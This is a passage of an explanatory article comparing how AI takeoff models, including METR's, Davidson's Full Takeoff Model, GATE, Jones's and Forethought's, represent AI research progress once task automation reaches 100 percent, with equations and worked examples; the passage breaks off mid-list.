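# How AI takeoff models represent research capability after full automation

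## What a task fraction measures, and why it stops at 100 percent

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Most forecasts of takeoff focus on AI research, because an AI that does AI research can help build its successor, which can then help more. Many modellers who describe this feedback loop with equations track progress using a task fraction, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from 0 to 100 percent. At 100 percent, called full automation, AI can perform every research task and progress no longer needs human researchers.

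The task fraction reaches its maximum of 100 percent when AI systems do every research task, but those systems can still become faster, more numerous and better at the work. Much of what people mean by takeoff happens after that point, so a takeoff model needs another variable to represent this later progress.

### Research as a production function

The standard tool is the production function, a formula from economics that gives the quantity of output for given quantities of each input. In models of AI research, the inputs are usually labour and experiment compute. Labour means the people or AIs who think up ideas, write the code and interpret the results. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test those ideas, which excludes the power used to run AI researchers or train the main model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites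 an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

The output is better software efficiency, meaning more capability from a given amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues define software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In their example, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

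Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A developer that doubles its training compute and triples its software efficiency has six times the effective compute, and most of these models treat that gain as equivalent to having six times the chips with the old software. Effective compute has no upper limit, unlike a task fraction, which can't exceed 100 percent.

A production function also has to specify how well one input can substitute for another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives two examples. Left and right shoes are complements, so a factory that doubles its output of left shoes alone gains almost nothing. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so a kitchen that runs short of one can use the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs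 when the relative price changes by one percent. At 0, the scarcer input alone determines output, as with shoes. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. At exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results, so more of either input always helps, but by less and less.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research has not been firmly established. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline specification, the two inputs were strong substitutes, but a second specification that accounted for the growing demands of frontier experiments gave an elasticity near zero.

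### What counts as a task

Task models divide research labour more finely, into jobs such as fixing a bug, designing an experiment or deciding what to work on next. They usually weight the jobs by working time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives ten times as much weight to a job that takes a human expert ten hours as to a job that takes one hour, so its task fraction is a share of human research hours.

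Measuring that share is hard. As Tadepalli notes, nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has come closest. Its staff sorted its model research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but they published only the totals. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported the figures for August 2026:

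- Claude "led" 26 percent of the work. It could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised.
- Claude led or "collaborated" on more than 90 percent, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close human direction.
- Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas that Anthropic measured.

The task fraction at one company in one month was 0, 26 or over 90 percent, depending on how much human involvement was allowed in a task counted as automated. Another possible measure is the share of code written by AI, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put above 80 percent in May 2026. Only the strictest count of tasks matches the equations below, which assume that a task assigned to AI takes no human time.

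A task fraction cannot exceed 100 percent because it is a share of a list of tasks, the ones research requires today. A task counts as done by AI whether the AI barely manages it or does it superbly in a thousandth of the time, and work that no human could do is not on the list. *GATE* (2025), a model of economy-wide automation from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also uses a fixed list, although new tasks could appear as automation proceeds, according to its documentation. Adding new tasks would not raise the limit, since the fraction would still be a share of the list.

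### A model built on the fraction alone

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note Kwa wrote in February 2026, shows how much a model can do with the task fraction alone. Kwa wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, the forecasting model introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and used eight parameters instead of its 33.

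Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 equally large tasks, with one person on each. When AI learns to do 50 of the tasks, the researchers move to the other 50, with two people on each. When AI can do 90 tasks, each of the remaining ten gets ten people. When it can do 99, all 100 researchers work on the last one. If L is the number of human researchers and f is the task fraction, human labour on each remaining task is proportional to L/(1−f).

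Kwa then assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, as in the shoe case, so research moves at the pace of its slowest task. He also assumes that the slowest task is always a human one. Total research labour therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1−f), which is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. At f = 1 the factor is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speedup of the whole job.

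The boost applies to labour, and labour is one input of two. The full equation for progress is

rate of change of S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute, and β expresses how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. A hundredfold labour boost thus raises research output by a factor of somewhere between 1.6 and 5 if compute stays the same, which is a good deal less dramatic than "100x" sounds.

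METR models the growth of f with a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near 0, rises steeply in the middle and flattens towards 1 without reaching it. f rises with effective compute, and a parameter v sets how steeply. Depending on where v falls in METR's range, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The table shows the arithmetic for α = 0.2 and 1/v = 2.5, both inside METR's ranges.

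| Task fraction f | Boost to research labour, 1/(1−f) | Resulting boost to research output, compute fixed | Effective compute, relative to the level that automates half of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 243 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 | about 98,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4 | about 32 million |

Near 100 percent, the task fraction barely changes while effective compute keeps growing. The last two rows differ by less than one percentage point of automation but by a factor of more than 300 in effective compute.

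The division by zero never happens because f follows a logistic curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. Substituting that curve into 1/(1−f) gives a labour boost of 1 + (E/E½)^v, where E is effective compute and E½ is the amount that automates half of all tasks. This is a power law, so the boost rises for as long as effective compute does. The model's underlying quantity has no upper limit, and f expresses it as a share between 0 and 1. Kwa describes keeping f below 1 as a deliberately conservative assumption, but it also keeps the formula usable. Even so, he cut off his simulated trajectories at 99.9999 percent for numerical stability, where the labour boost is a millionfold.

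In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding automation instead levels off at 105 percent by default, so it crosses 100 percent at a definite level of capability. METR's note calls the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary, which seems fair because the extra five points don't correspond to anything real.

Some of Kwa's own later evidence suggests that zero substitution is too strict. His July 2026 note starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding would then only free the coding half of the day for other work, so researchers could do at most twice as much of that work and use at most twice as much code. AI may well write wordier or less useful code,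 but this would have to inflate the count fourfold to explain the eightfold increase. Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution is probably 0.5 or higher. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The result also carries over only loosely to a long list of tasks, because dividing work into coding and everything else is much coarser.

If Tadepalli is right, automating a given fraction of tasks, f, can boost labour more than METR's formula allows. His general formula for the ceiling on that boost is 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is the square of METR's, so at 90 percent automation it is 100 rather than 10. Both formulas divide by zero at full automation.

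### The labour that the model leaves out

In METR's note, each automated task receives C × S/f of AI labour, but the model doesn't use this quantity because Kwa assumes that humans work more slowly than AIs and are always the bottleneck. The forecast is therefore the same for a thousand AI researchers as for a billion.

That shortcut is reasonable at 50 percent automation but poor at 99.99 percent. Tadepalli's model shows where it fails. Suppose AI supplies 99 times as much research labour as the humans do. The laboratory can then have at most 100 times its original labour, counting both humans and AIs, and it reaches that limit when f is 0.99. Raising f further adds nothing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks, whereas METR's formula would keep rising to 1,000 and 10,000. Past 0.99, the result depends on the amount of AI labour, which at f = 1 is the only labour that research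 needs.

The median run of Kwa's model reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. Most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035, and growing compute contributes more of that increase than labour does. Kwa offers these results as predictions about timelines, meaning when AI can take over coding or match the best human researchers, but not about takeoff, the time from there to superintelligence. He excludes takeoff because his model does not separate research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments, from software engineering. The AI Futures Model does separate them, and in its second phase superhuman taste speeds up research further after coding is fully automated. Kwa writes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if such taste makes AI development many times more efficient.

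### What "fully automated" leaves open

A forecast of when AI research will be fully automated is little help in predicting what happens next. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that a company could automate its research by replacing each human with either one slightly better AI or a million far better ones. The task fraction is 100 percent in both cases, but the company has about as much research labour as before in the first case and many times as much in the second.

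More careful definitions do not remove the ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the state in which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. This sets only a minimum, so it includes any capability above that level. It also separates ability from use, since a company might keep employing human researchers out of habit or because regulation requires it. Forethought instead assumes a starting level for its model of 30 AI copies for each human researcher, with every copy as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast.

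Three things can grow beyond that starting point while the task fraction stays at 100 percent. Serial speed is how fast one AI researcher completes a task compared with a human. Quantity is how many AI researchers work in parallel. Quality is how good each one's work is, apart from its speed and the number of copies. Forethought illustrates all three with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute might make possible. A company would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Each would also be better than the top human expert, by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

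Speed, quantity and quality also begin to increase before full automation. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, when the fully autonomous share of its research was still zero. Quality is harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that compared Claude with human researchers in choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The trend is informative for now, but this measure, like the task fraction, cannot exceed 100 percent, and modelling takeoff requires an estimate of how much better than the human's choices the AI's can get.

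Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the usual philosophical source for it. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group, and it does best on problems that divide into separate parts. This is slightly more than quantity, since it also depends on how well the members work together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, which faster or more numerous animals probably would not close.

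Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two. He also thought that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that, for practical purposes, greater speed or numbers could not solve directly. Anyone who models research after full automation has to take a position on this second claim, if only by choosing which variable can grow.

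Tadepalli and Epoch AI keep the task fraction and add a second variable, AI output per automated task, which can keep rising after the fraction has nearly stopped. Forethought starts at full automation and treats better software as more AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to software. The AI Futures Model has a separate variable for research taste, which can rise well beyond that of the best human researchers. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assigns a progress multiplier to each of a series of capability milestones. The multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with human researchers alone.

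## Task models in which AI output per task keeps growing

The smallest change to a task model is to keep the task fraction and let AI output on each automated task continue to rise. A laboratory whose AIs already write all its code can still get more or better code a year later. Modellers who take this view see no need for a new variable after full automation, because their equations already include output per task, which has no upper limit.

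Economists describe automation as advancing on two margins. On the extensive margin, AI takes over tasks that humans used to do, so the automated fraction of tasks rises. On the intensive margin, AI produces more on the tasks it already does. Kwa's model includes only the extensive margin because he assumes that the tasks humans still do always limit the rate of research. Once AI does every task, automation can advance only on the intensive margin.

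### The two margins at 50 percent automation

Tom Davidson worked out the effect of both margins for his Full Takeoff Model, presented in a 2023 study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and, as in METR's note, the human workers move to the other half, doubling human output on each remaining task. If AI output on each automated task matches this doubled output, total output doubles. This effect is the extensive margin, and it again multiplies output by 1/(1−f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated.

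AI output per task then grows past the human level, because a company can run far more AIs than it can hire people. How much this adds depends on how well plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Let a be AI output on each automated task and h be human output on each remaining one. Then

total output = [f × a^θ + (1−f) × h^θ]^(1/θ)

where θ is the substitution exponent. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and the further θ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task determines the result. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−θ). Davidson's best guess for θ is −0.5, an elasticity of two thirds, and he describes the evidence for it as only weakly relevant.

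With half the tasks automated and h at 2, total output is twice its original level when AI only matches the humans on each task. It is 4.6 times the original level when AI produces ten times as much per task as the humans do, 6.6 times at a hundred times as much, and 8 times in the limit of infinitely many AIs. For any automated fraction f, the ceiling is the cube of 1/(1−f), which Tadepalli's formula also gives for an elasticity of two thirds. At 75 percent automation, output is between 4 and 64 times its original level, depending on how many AIs are running.

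At full automation, the human term drops out of the formula, so total output equals a and no longer has a ceiling. Ten times as much AI output on every task now means ten times as much total output, whereas at 50 percent automation the same increase only raised the total from 2 to 4.6.

### How the Full Takeoff Model computes AI labour

The model as a whole covers the world economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation as inputs. The outputs determine, for the next time step, how much capital and compute the world has and how many tasks AI can do, and the calculation repeats.

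The fraction of tasks AI can perform depends on the largest training run so far. Davidson measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps chips perform, and adjusts the count to the efficiency of 2020 software. In his best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 operations produces AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020.

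Automating a task requires enough compute as well as the ability to perform it. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, gives the example of a world where people write a billion emails a day. AI automates email only when there is enough compute for AIs to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The model therefore has to track the number of AIs as well as their abilities, and this number is what keeps growing after 100 percent automation.

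The number of AIs equals the compute available for running them, multiplied by software efficiency and divided by the compute one AI needs. Davidson's best guess is that an AI as good as a human professional needs 10^16 operations per second with 2020 software. Suppose a company has chips that perform 10^22 operations per second for its AI researchers, and its software is 100 times as efficient as in 2020. It can run 100 million AIs, or a million per task if they are spread evenly over 100 research tasks. If software efficiency doubles, each task gets two million AIs, even if the company buys no more chips and the fraction of tasks automated stays the same.

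Under Davidson's best-guess assumptions, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time it first trained one, compared with tens of thousands of people then working on frontier AI software. The figure is so high because he expected training to take a huge amount of compute, and enough chips for a training run of 10^36 operations could run a vast number of copies afterwards. He notes that if training took less than 10^28 operations, there might be too few chips to run enough AIs to speed up research much.

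The finite supply of AI labour also avoids the division by zero in simpler models. Davidson compares his simulation with a toy model in which the speed of progress is 1/x, where x is the remaining fraction of the distance to full automation. Covering the last 80 percent takes 0.32 units of time, compared with 0.8 at a constant speed of 1. This is 2.5 times faster and matches the simulated effect of automation from 20 to 100 percent. But the toy model's speed becomes infinite at x = 0, while progress at that point in the simulation depends on how many AIs the chips can run.

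In Davidson's model, the number of AIs grows after full automation with spending on chips to run them, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency. The additional AIs then improve the software and chips further. The model also includes a parallelization penalty, so ten researchers achieve more in ten years than a hundred do in one, and it limits how efficient software and hardware can become.

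A further restriction, which matters more for research, is that "full automation" in the model covers only cognitive tasks, and a fixed share of tasks isn't cognitive. Machines and equipment do these tasks in the economy and in hardware research, and experiment compute does them in software research. Output is therefore never quite proportional to the number of AIs, even at a task fraction of 100 percent. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AIs with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. (A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the first figure at four.) He doesn't give a matching figure for software research, which would be the most relevant one for a software intelligence explosion.

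### Davidson's forecast for the period after full automation

Davidson uses "takeoff" for the years between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median for this is about three years across the economy, or just over four if one counts only tasks in hardware and software research. What happens next is mostly a separate discussion, and he lists it among the limitations of the framework that he focuses on "the transition to AGI rather than the aftermath". (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional.)

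Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows in less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down. Software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year on human effort alone. By the time of full automation, AIs would supply more than ten times as much labour for software research, and they would never sleep and might think much faster than people. He infers that the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less. Computing power would also be growing fast, because AI would have been designing chips and improving factories for some years.

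He says this may not happen if further software improvements have become much harder to find by then, or if research has to wait for expensive experiments or months-long training runs. Even so, he expects superintelligence within a year.

This forecast requires assuming that the progress that increases the number of AIs also makes each AI better, and estimating by how much. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the formula for output at full automation multiplies money, chips and software efficiency to get a number of AIs. A thousandfold increase could therefore mean a thousand times as many human-level AIs, which is not superintelligence in his sense. The assumption is plausible, since better software also improves the AI that a given training run produces.

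Davidson concedes part of the point in his later work. Forethought says his 2023 model includes partial automation and rising hardware spending, while its own 2025 model "more carefully models the dynamics of software progress after full automation".

### Digital workers in GATE

Epoch AI describes the intensive margin in GATE as an increase in the number of "digital worker" equivalents available for automated tasks. Both margins depend on effective compute. A developer can spend compute on training, which makes AI capable of more tasks, or on running the AIs it already has, which puts more digital workers on each task. In the model, digital workers can also come to need fewer resources than humans for the same work.

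The feedback loop in GATE runs through investment. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for chips, data centres and research into better hardware and software, which allow more automation. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The economy gets more software research by spending more on it, and the model has no separate term for a better choice of experiments.

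Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that economic growth in the GATE model during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. The model assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable, but Epoch AI doesn't claim that it describes research well after that point. Epoch AI lists as a limitation that effective compute "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension". This is a serious restriction after full automation, because an algorithm that makes AI cheaper to run and one that makes it a better scientist both appear as more effective compute.

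### A model in which machines can be better at some tasks than others

Task models need not have either difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes output on a machine task as m × x, where x is the amount of machine input and m is the machine's productivity at that particular task. m can exceed the human level. A telescope is already far better than the eye, and a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take Jones a lifetime by hand.

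Jones combines the tasks with a substitution exponent θ, as Davidson does, and asks how fast research advances on a given budget if the laboratory divides the money optimally between people and machines. He then describes the machines with two numbers, the share of tasks they do (the extensive margin) and M, an average of their productivities that gives the most weight to low values (the intensive margin).

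The table shows how the rate of progress changes when machines initially do half of the research tasks and account for a third of spending, with θ = −1. The last row applies Jones's formula to a case he doesn't work out.

| Change | Rate of progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for half of those machine tasks | 1.44 |
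| Machines take over all human tasks, with M unchanged | 2.25 |
| Machines take over 25 percent of human tasks, with M infinite | 4 |
| Machines take over 90 percent of human tasks, with M infinite | 225 |
| Machines take over all human tasks, and M rises tenfold | 22.5 |

As long as humans do any of the tasks, even infinite machine productivity (M) leads to a finite speedup. Jones concludes that automating more tasks matters more than excelling at a few. After full automation, no tasks are left to automate, and his formula implies that the rate of progress rises in direct proportion to M. A tenfold gain in M makes progress ten times faster, at least at first. Further improvements may become harder to find over time.

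This proportionality requires machines to get better at every task, including those that aren't cognitive. Jones mentions software design and pure mathematics as fields where nearly all tasks are cognitive, so superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. AI research doesn't fit that description very well, because much of its compute goes to experiments. A smarter AI can choose better experiments, but it doesn't make the chips that run them any faster. If experiments count as separate tasks with their own productivity, they limit M in the same way that human tasks limit the rate of progress before full automation.

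How strongly they do so depends on θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. That work compared teams of human researchers, so applying its estimates to machines is a considerable extrapolation.

### An example of uneven superhuman skill

Suppose AI research consists of two equally important tasks, writing code and choosing experiments. An AI is 100 times as productive as a human at writing code and equally productive at choosing experiments. Both tasks are automated, so the task fraction is 100 percent. The average of the two productivities is 50.5, but research speeds up by far less than a factor of 50.

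Let θ be −2, which makes the tasks rather poor substitutes, with an elasticity of one third. If the laboratory splits its compute evenly, with one unit for each task, output is

[½ × 100^(−2) + ½ × 1^(−2)]^(−1/2) ≈ 1.4

compared with 1 for an AI at the human level on both. Nearly all the superhuman coding goes to waste, because there aren't enough good experiments to write code for.

A sensible laboratory would move compute from coding to choosing experiments. In Jones's formula for M, which assumes the best possible division, the exponent −2 becomes −2/3:

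[½ × 100^(−2/3) + ½ × 1^(−2/3)]^(−3/2) ≈ 2.6

The laboratory reaches this output by putting about 96 percent of its compute into the task at which its AI is only as good as a human. This reallocation nearly doubles output, but output is still only about a twentieth of the level implied by the simple average.

Even infinite skill at coding would only raise output from 2.6 to 2.8, whereas doubling the AI's skill at choosing experiments would raise it to 5.1. Davidson describes the mechanism in his own model, where output on a task increases so much once AI automates it that the task becomes less important to production. Jones and Tonetti (a different Jones), who study automation across the whole economy, call the tasks that limit output weak links. In their model, too, total output stays finite even with infinite output on every task but one.

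The example shows a problem with measuring progress after full automation by AI's most impressive abilities. It is less of a problem for models based on the number of AIs. If the laboratory gets ten times as much compute, or its AIs need a tenth as much compute to run, output on both tasks rises tenfold and the total rises from 2.6 to 26. Uneven skill lowers the starting level but doesn't slow the growth that comes from running more AIs, provided that extra copies are as useful for choosing experiments as for writing code. This is doubtful, since a thousand copies with mediocre judgment may well all choose the same experiment, and not a very good one.

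### The case for keeping the task model

Defenders of the approach can still point out that it works both before and after full automation. Forethought had to assume how many AI copies there would be at the start and how fast they would think, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model the number of AIs at full automation follows from the compute and software that made it possible. The shift from partial to full automation is also gradual, as it presumably would be in a real company, where AIs would already be doing far more than human amounts of everything else when people handed over the last few tasks.

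They can also reply that output per task can include more than the number of workers. Jones's m rises whenever a machine gets more done with the same input, whether it works faster or better. If choosing experiments is on the list of tasks, an AI with superhuman judgement has a high m for that task. Jones proposes measuring m as the ratio of AI's correct solutions per dollar to people's. Unlike a percentage score, that ratio has no maximum. He suggests starting with benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade individually. The best AI in the 2025 study managed 21 percent of them.

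The ratio is easy to calculate when a solution is either right or wrong, as in a replication. To calculate it for the choice of a research direction, someone would have to decide how many ordinary choices one excellent choice is worth. If such a number exists, a task model can include quality without a new variable, but the modeller still has to find the number and specify how it grows. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes an estimate of this number.

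## Models that count better software as more AI researchers

Modellers can measure an improvement in AI quality by the number of extra researchers that would speed up progress by the same amount. If a smarter AI advances research as much as two copies of the old one, the improvement counts as a doubling of the workforce. Modellers then don't need a list of tasks. They can start at full automation, when AIs supply all the research labour, and track how that labour grows as software improves.

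*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets out this approach. Tom Davidson, who had built the Full Takeoff Model, then worked with Tom Houlden to turn the approach into a numerical forecast in a Forethought paper published in August 2025. Both papers hold compute fixed after full automation to find out whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The authors call this a software intelligence explosion.

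### A workforce of paper-writing AIs

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which all AI progress consists of writing papers. Every AI writes one paper a month. The papers never make an AI more productive, but they reduce the compute it needs, so the same chips can run more AIs.

Suppose the company starts with one AI that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the company can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, but the company has only twice as many AIs to write them, so each doubling takes 50 percent longer and progress keeps slowing.

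If the work needed for each doubling instead grows by only half each time, from two papers to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the toy model then produces infinitely many doublings within eight months.

Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much work as the previous one. This condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r, the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. Below 1, progress slows. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs 1.5 times as much.

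Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in frontier AI from software and hardware combined. With r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

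### Full automation as 900 times the labour

A forecast also needs a more realistic starting point than a single AI. Forethought assumes 30 AI copies for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, so the copies supply 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour of the humans they replace.

The figure of 900 is an assumption, but Davidson and Houlden show how a company might reach a similar number. Suppose its chips perform 10^21 operations per second, and an AI gets as much research done per operation as a human brain, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. The company can then run the equivalent of a million people. If it used to employ a thousand researchers, it now has about a thousand AI workers for each of them.

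Real AIs will be better at some tasks than others, so the paper's definition of full automation also includes any AI that has the same effect on the pace of progress as the 30-by-30 workforce would.

They deliberately chose a moderate amount of labour. If full automation meant only ten times the human labour, their simulated explosion would start slowly and might last for years, which would make the assumption of fixed compute hard to defend. If it meant 100,000 times the human labour, much of the explosion would have happened before the simulation began.

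### The equations and the doubling-time rule

The model in the Forethought paper has three equations:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is software efficiency, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, which stays constant. R is the combined research input, and a, b, c and d only set the scale. As in METR's equation, α sets how much labour matters and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is below 1, is the parallelization penalty.

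The second equation is the Cobb-Douglas case, so more labour always helps, even if experiment compute never grows. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. It means the model cannot represent research stopping for lack of chips.

The third equation closes the feedback loop by making research labour proportional to software efficiency, so a company whose software becomes twice as efficient has twice as much research labour. The model has no separate variable for how clever the AIs are.

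To see how fast S grows, substitute the third equation into the second and the result into the first. With C fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). The term λα captures the help from extra labour, and β captures the growing difficulty. Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse of that:

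next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β−λα)

If β is smaller than λα, the doublings get shorter. Davidson and Houlden rewrite the rule with two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This r is the returns parameter from before, now derived from the equations. The other quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of AI labour doubled overnight. The median estimates are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, which give p = 0.3. Doubling AI labour then makes progress only about 23 percent faster, because the AIs get in each other's way and have to share the same compute for experiments.

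For a given r, p doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, but it greatly affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson's example with r = 3 left out the parallelization penalty and the limits from compute, which amounts to setting p to 1. Each doubling then took 37 percent less time than the one before. With p = 0.3, it takes only 13 percent less. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before if p = 1, but only 9 percent longer if p = 0.3.

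### The median case, doubling by doubling

Forethought assumes that software efficiency, measured in these units of research labour, had recently been doubling every three months. In the median case, full automation makes progress only 8 times faster, even with 900 times the labour. Forethought chose this factor of 8 after comparing several estimates, some from surveys of AI researchers. The first doubling therefore takes about 11 days, which is three months divided by 8.

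With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent in the rule is −0.05, so each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the one before. The pace of progress doubles only after 20 doublings of software, when software is a million times as efficient. Because the reductions compound, software efficiency would still become infinite after about 11 months if r stayed at 1.2.

Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. Their median ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight software doublings. The ceiling is therefore 88 doublings away, and r drops below 1 after 15 of them. The table applies the rule with r held at 1.2 and with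 r falling.

| Doubling | Days it takes if r stays at 1.2 | Days it takes if r falls | Software efficiency afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 | 11.4 | 2 |
| 2nd | 11.0 | 11.0 | 4 |
| 5th | 9.9 | 10.1 | 32 |
| 10th | 8.3 | 9.0 | about 1,000 |
| 20th | 5.9 | 8.7 | about 1 million |
| 30th | 4.2 | 11.7 | about 1 billion |

When r falls, the doubling time reaches its minimum of 8.6 days around the 16th doubling, and by the 30th it is slightly longer than at the start. The median case is therefore close to steady exponential growth for most of the first year, and most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump by a factor of 8. The company completes about 35 doublings in that year, equivalent to a little over four years of overall AI progress at the old rate.

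### Smarter AIs as extra workers

Forethought counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when an increase in speed or capability accelerates AI research by the same amount. Eth and Davidson use the same convention after the toy model, and describe it as just a choice of units. Forethought doesn't intend a billionfold rise in software efficiency to mean a billion times as many copies of the same AI, which wouldn't be possible.

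This choice affects how r should be estimated from data. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Training efficiency measures how little compute a company needs to train an AI, but their model requires a measure of how much research that AI will then do.

They convert one into the other by considering a company whose training efficiency has doubled. The company can train a smarter model, as if it had twice the compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the extra intelligence is worth about 1.2 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2. The company can also make the model somewhat smaller than it would otherwise need to be, so each copy takes less compute to run, which adds half a doubling. The total is between 1.7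 and 2.5 doublings of research labour. They put more weight on the machine-learning experiments and settle on 2, so r rises from 1.4 to 2.8.

Four further adjustments bring it down to the median of 1.2:

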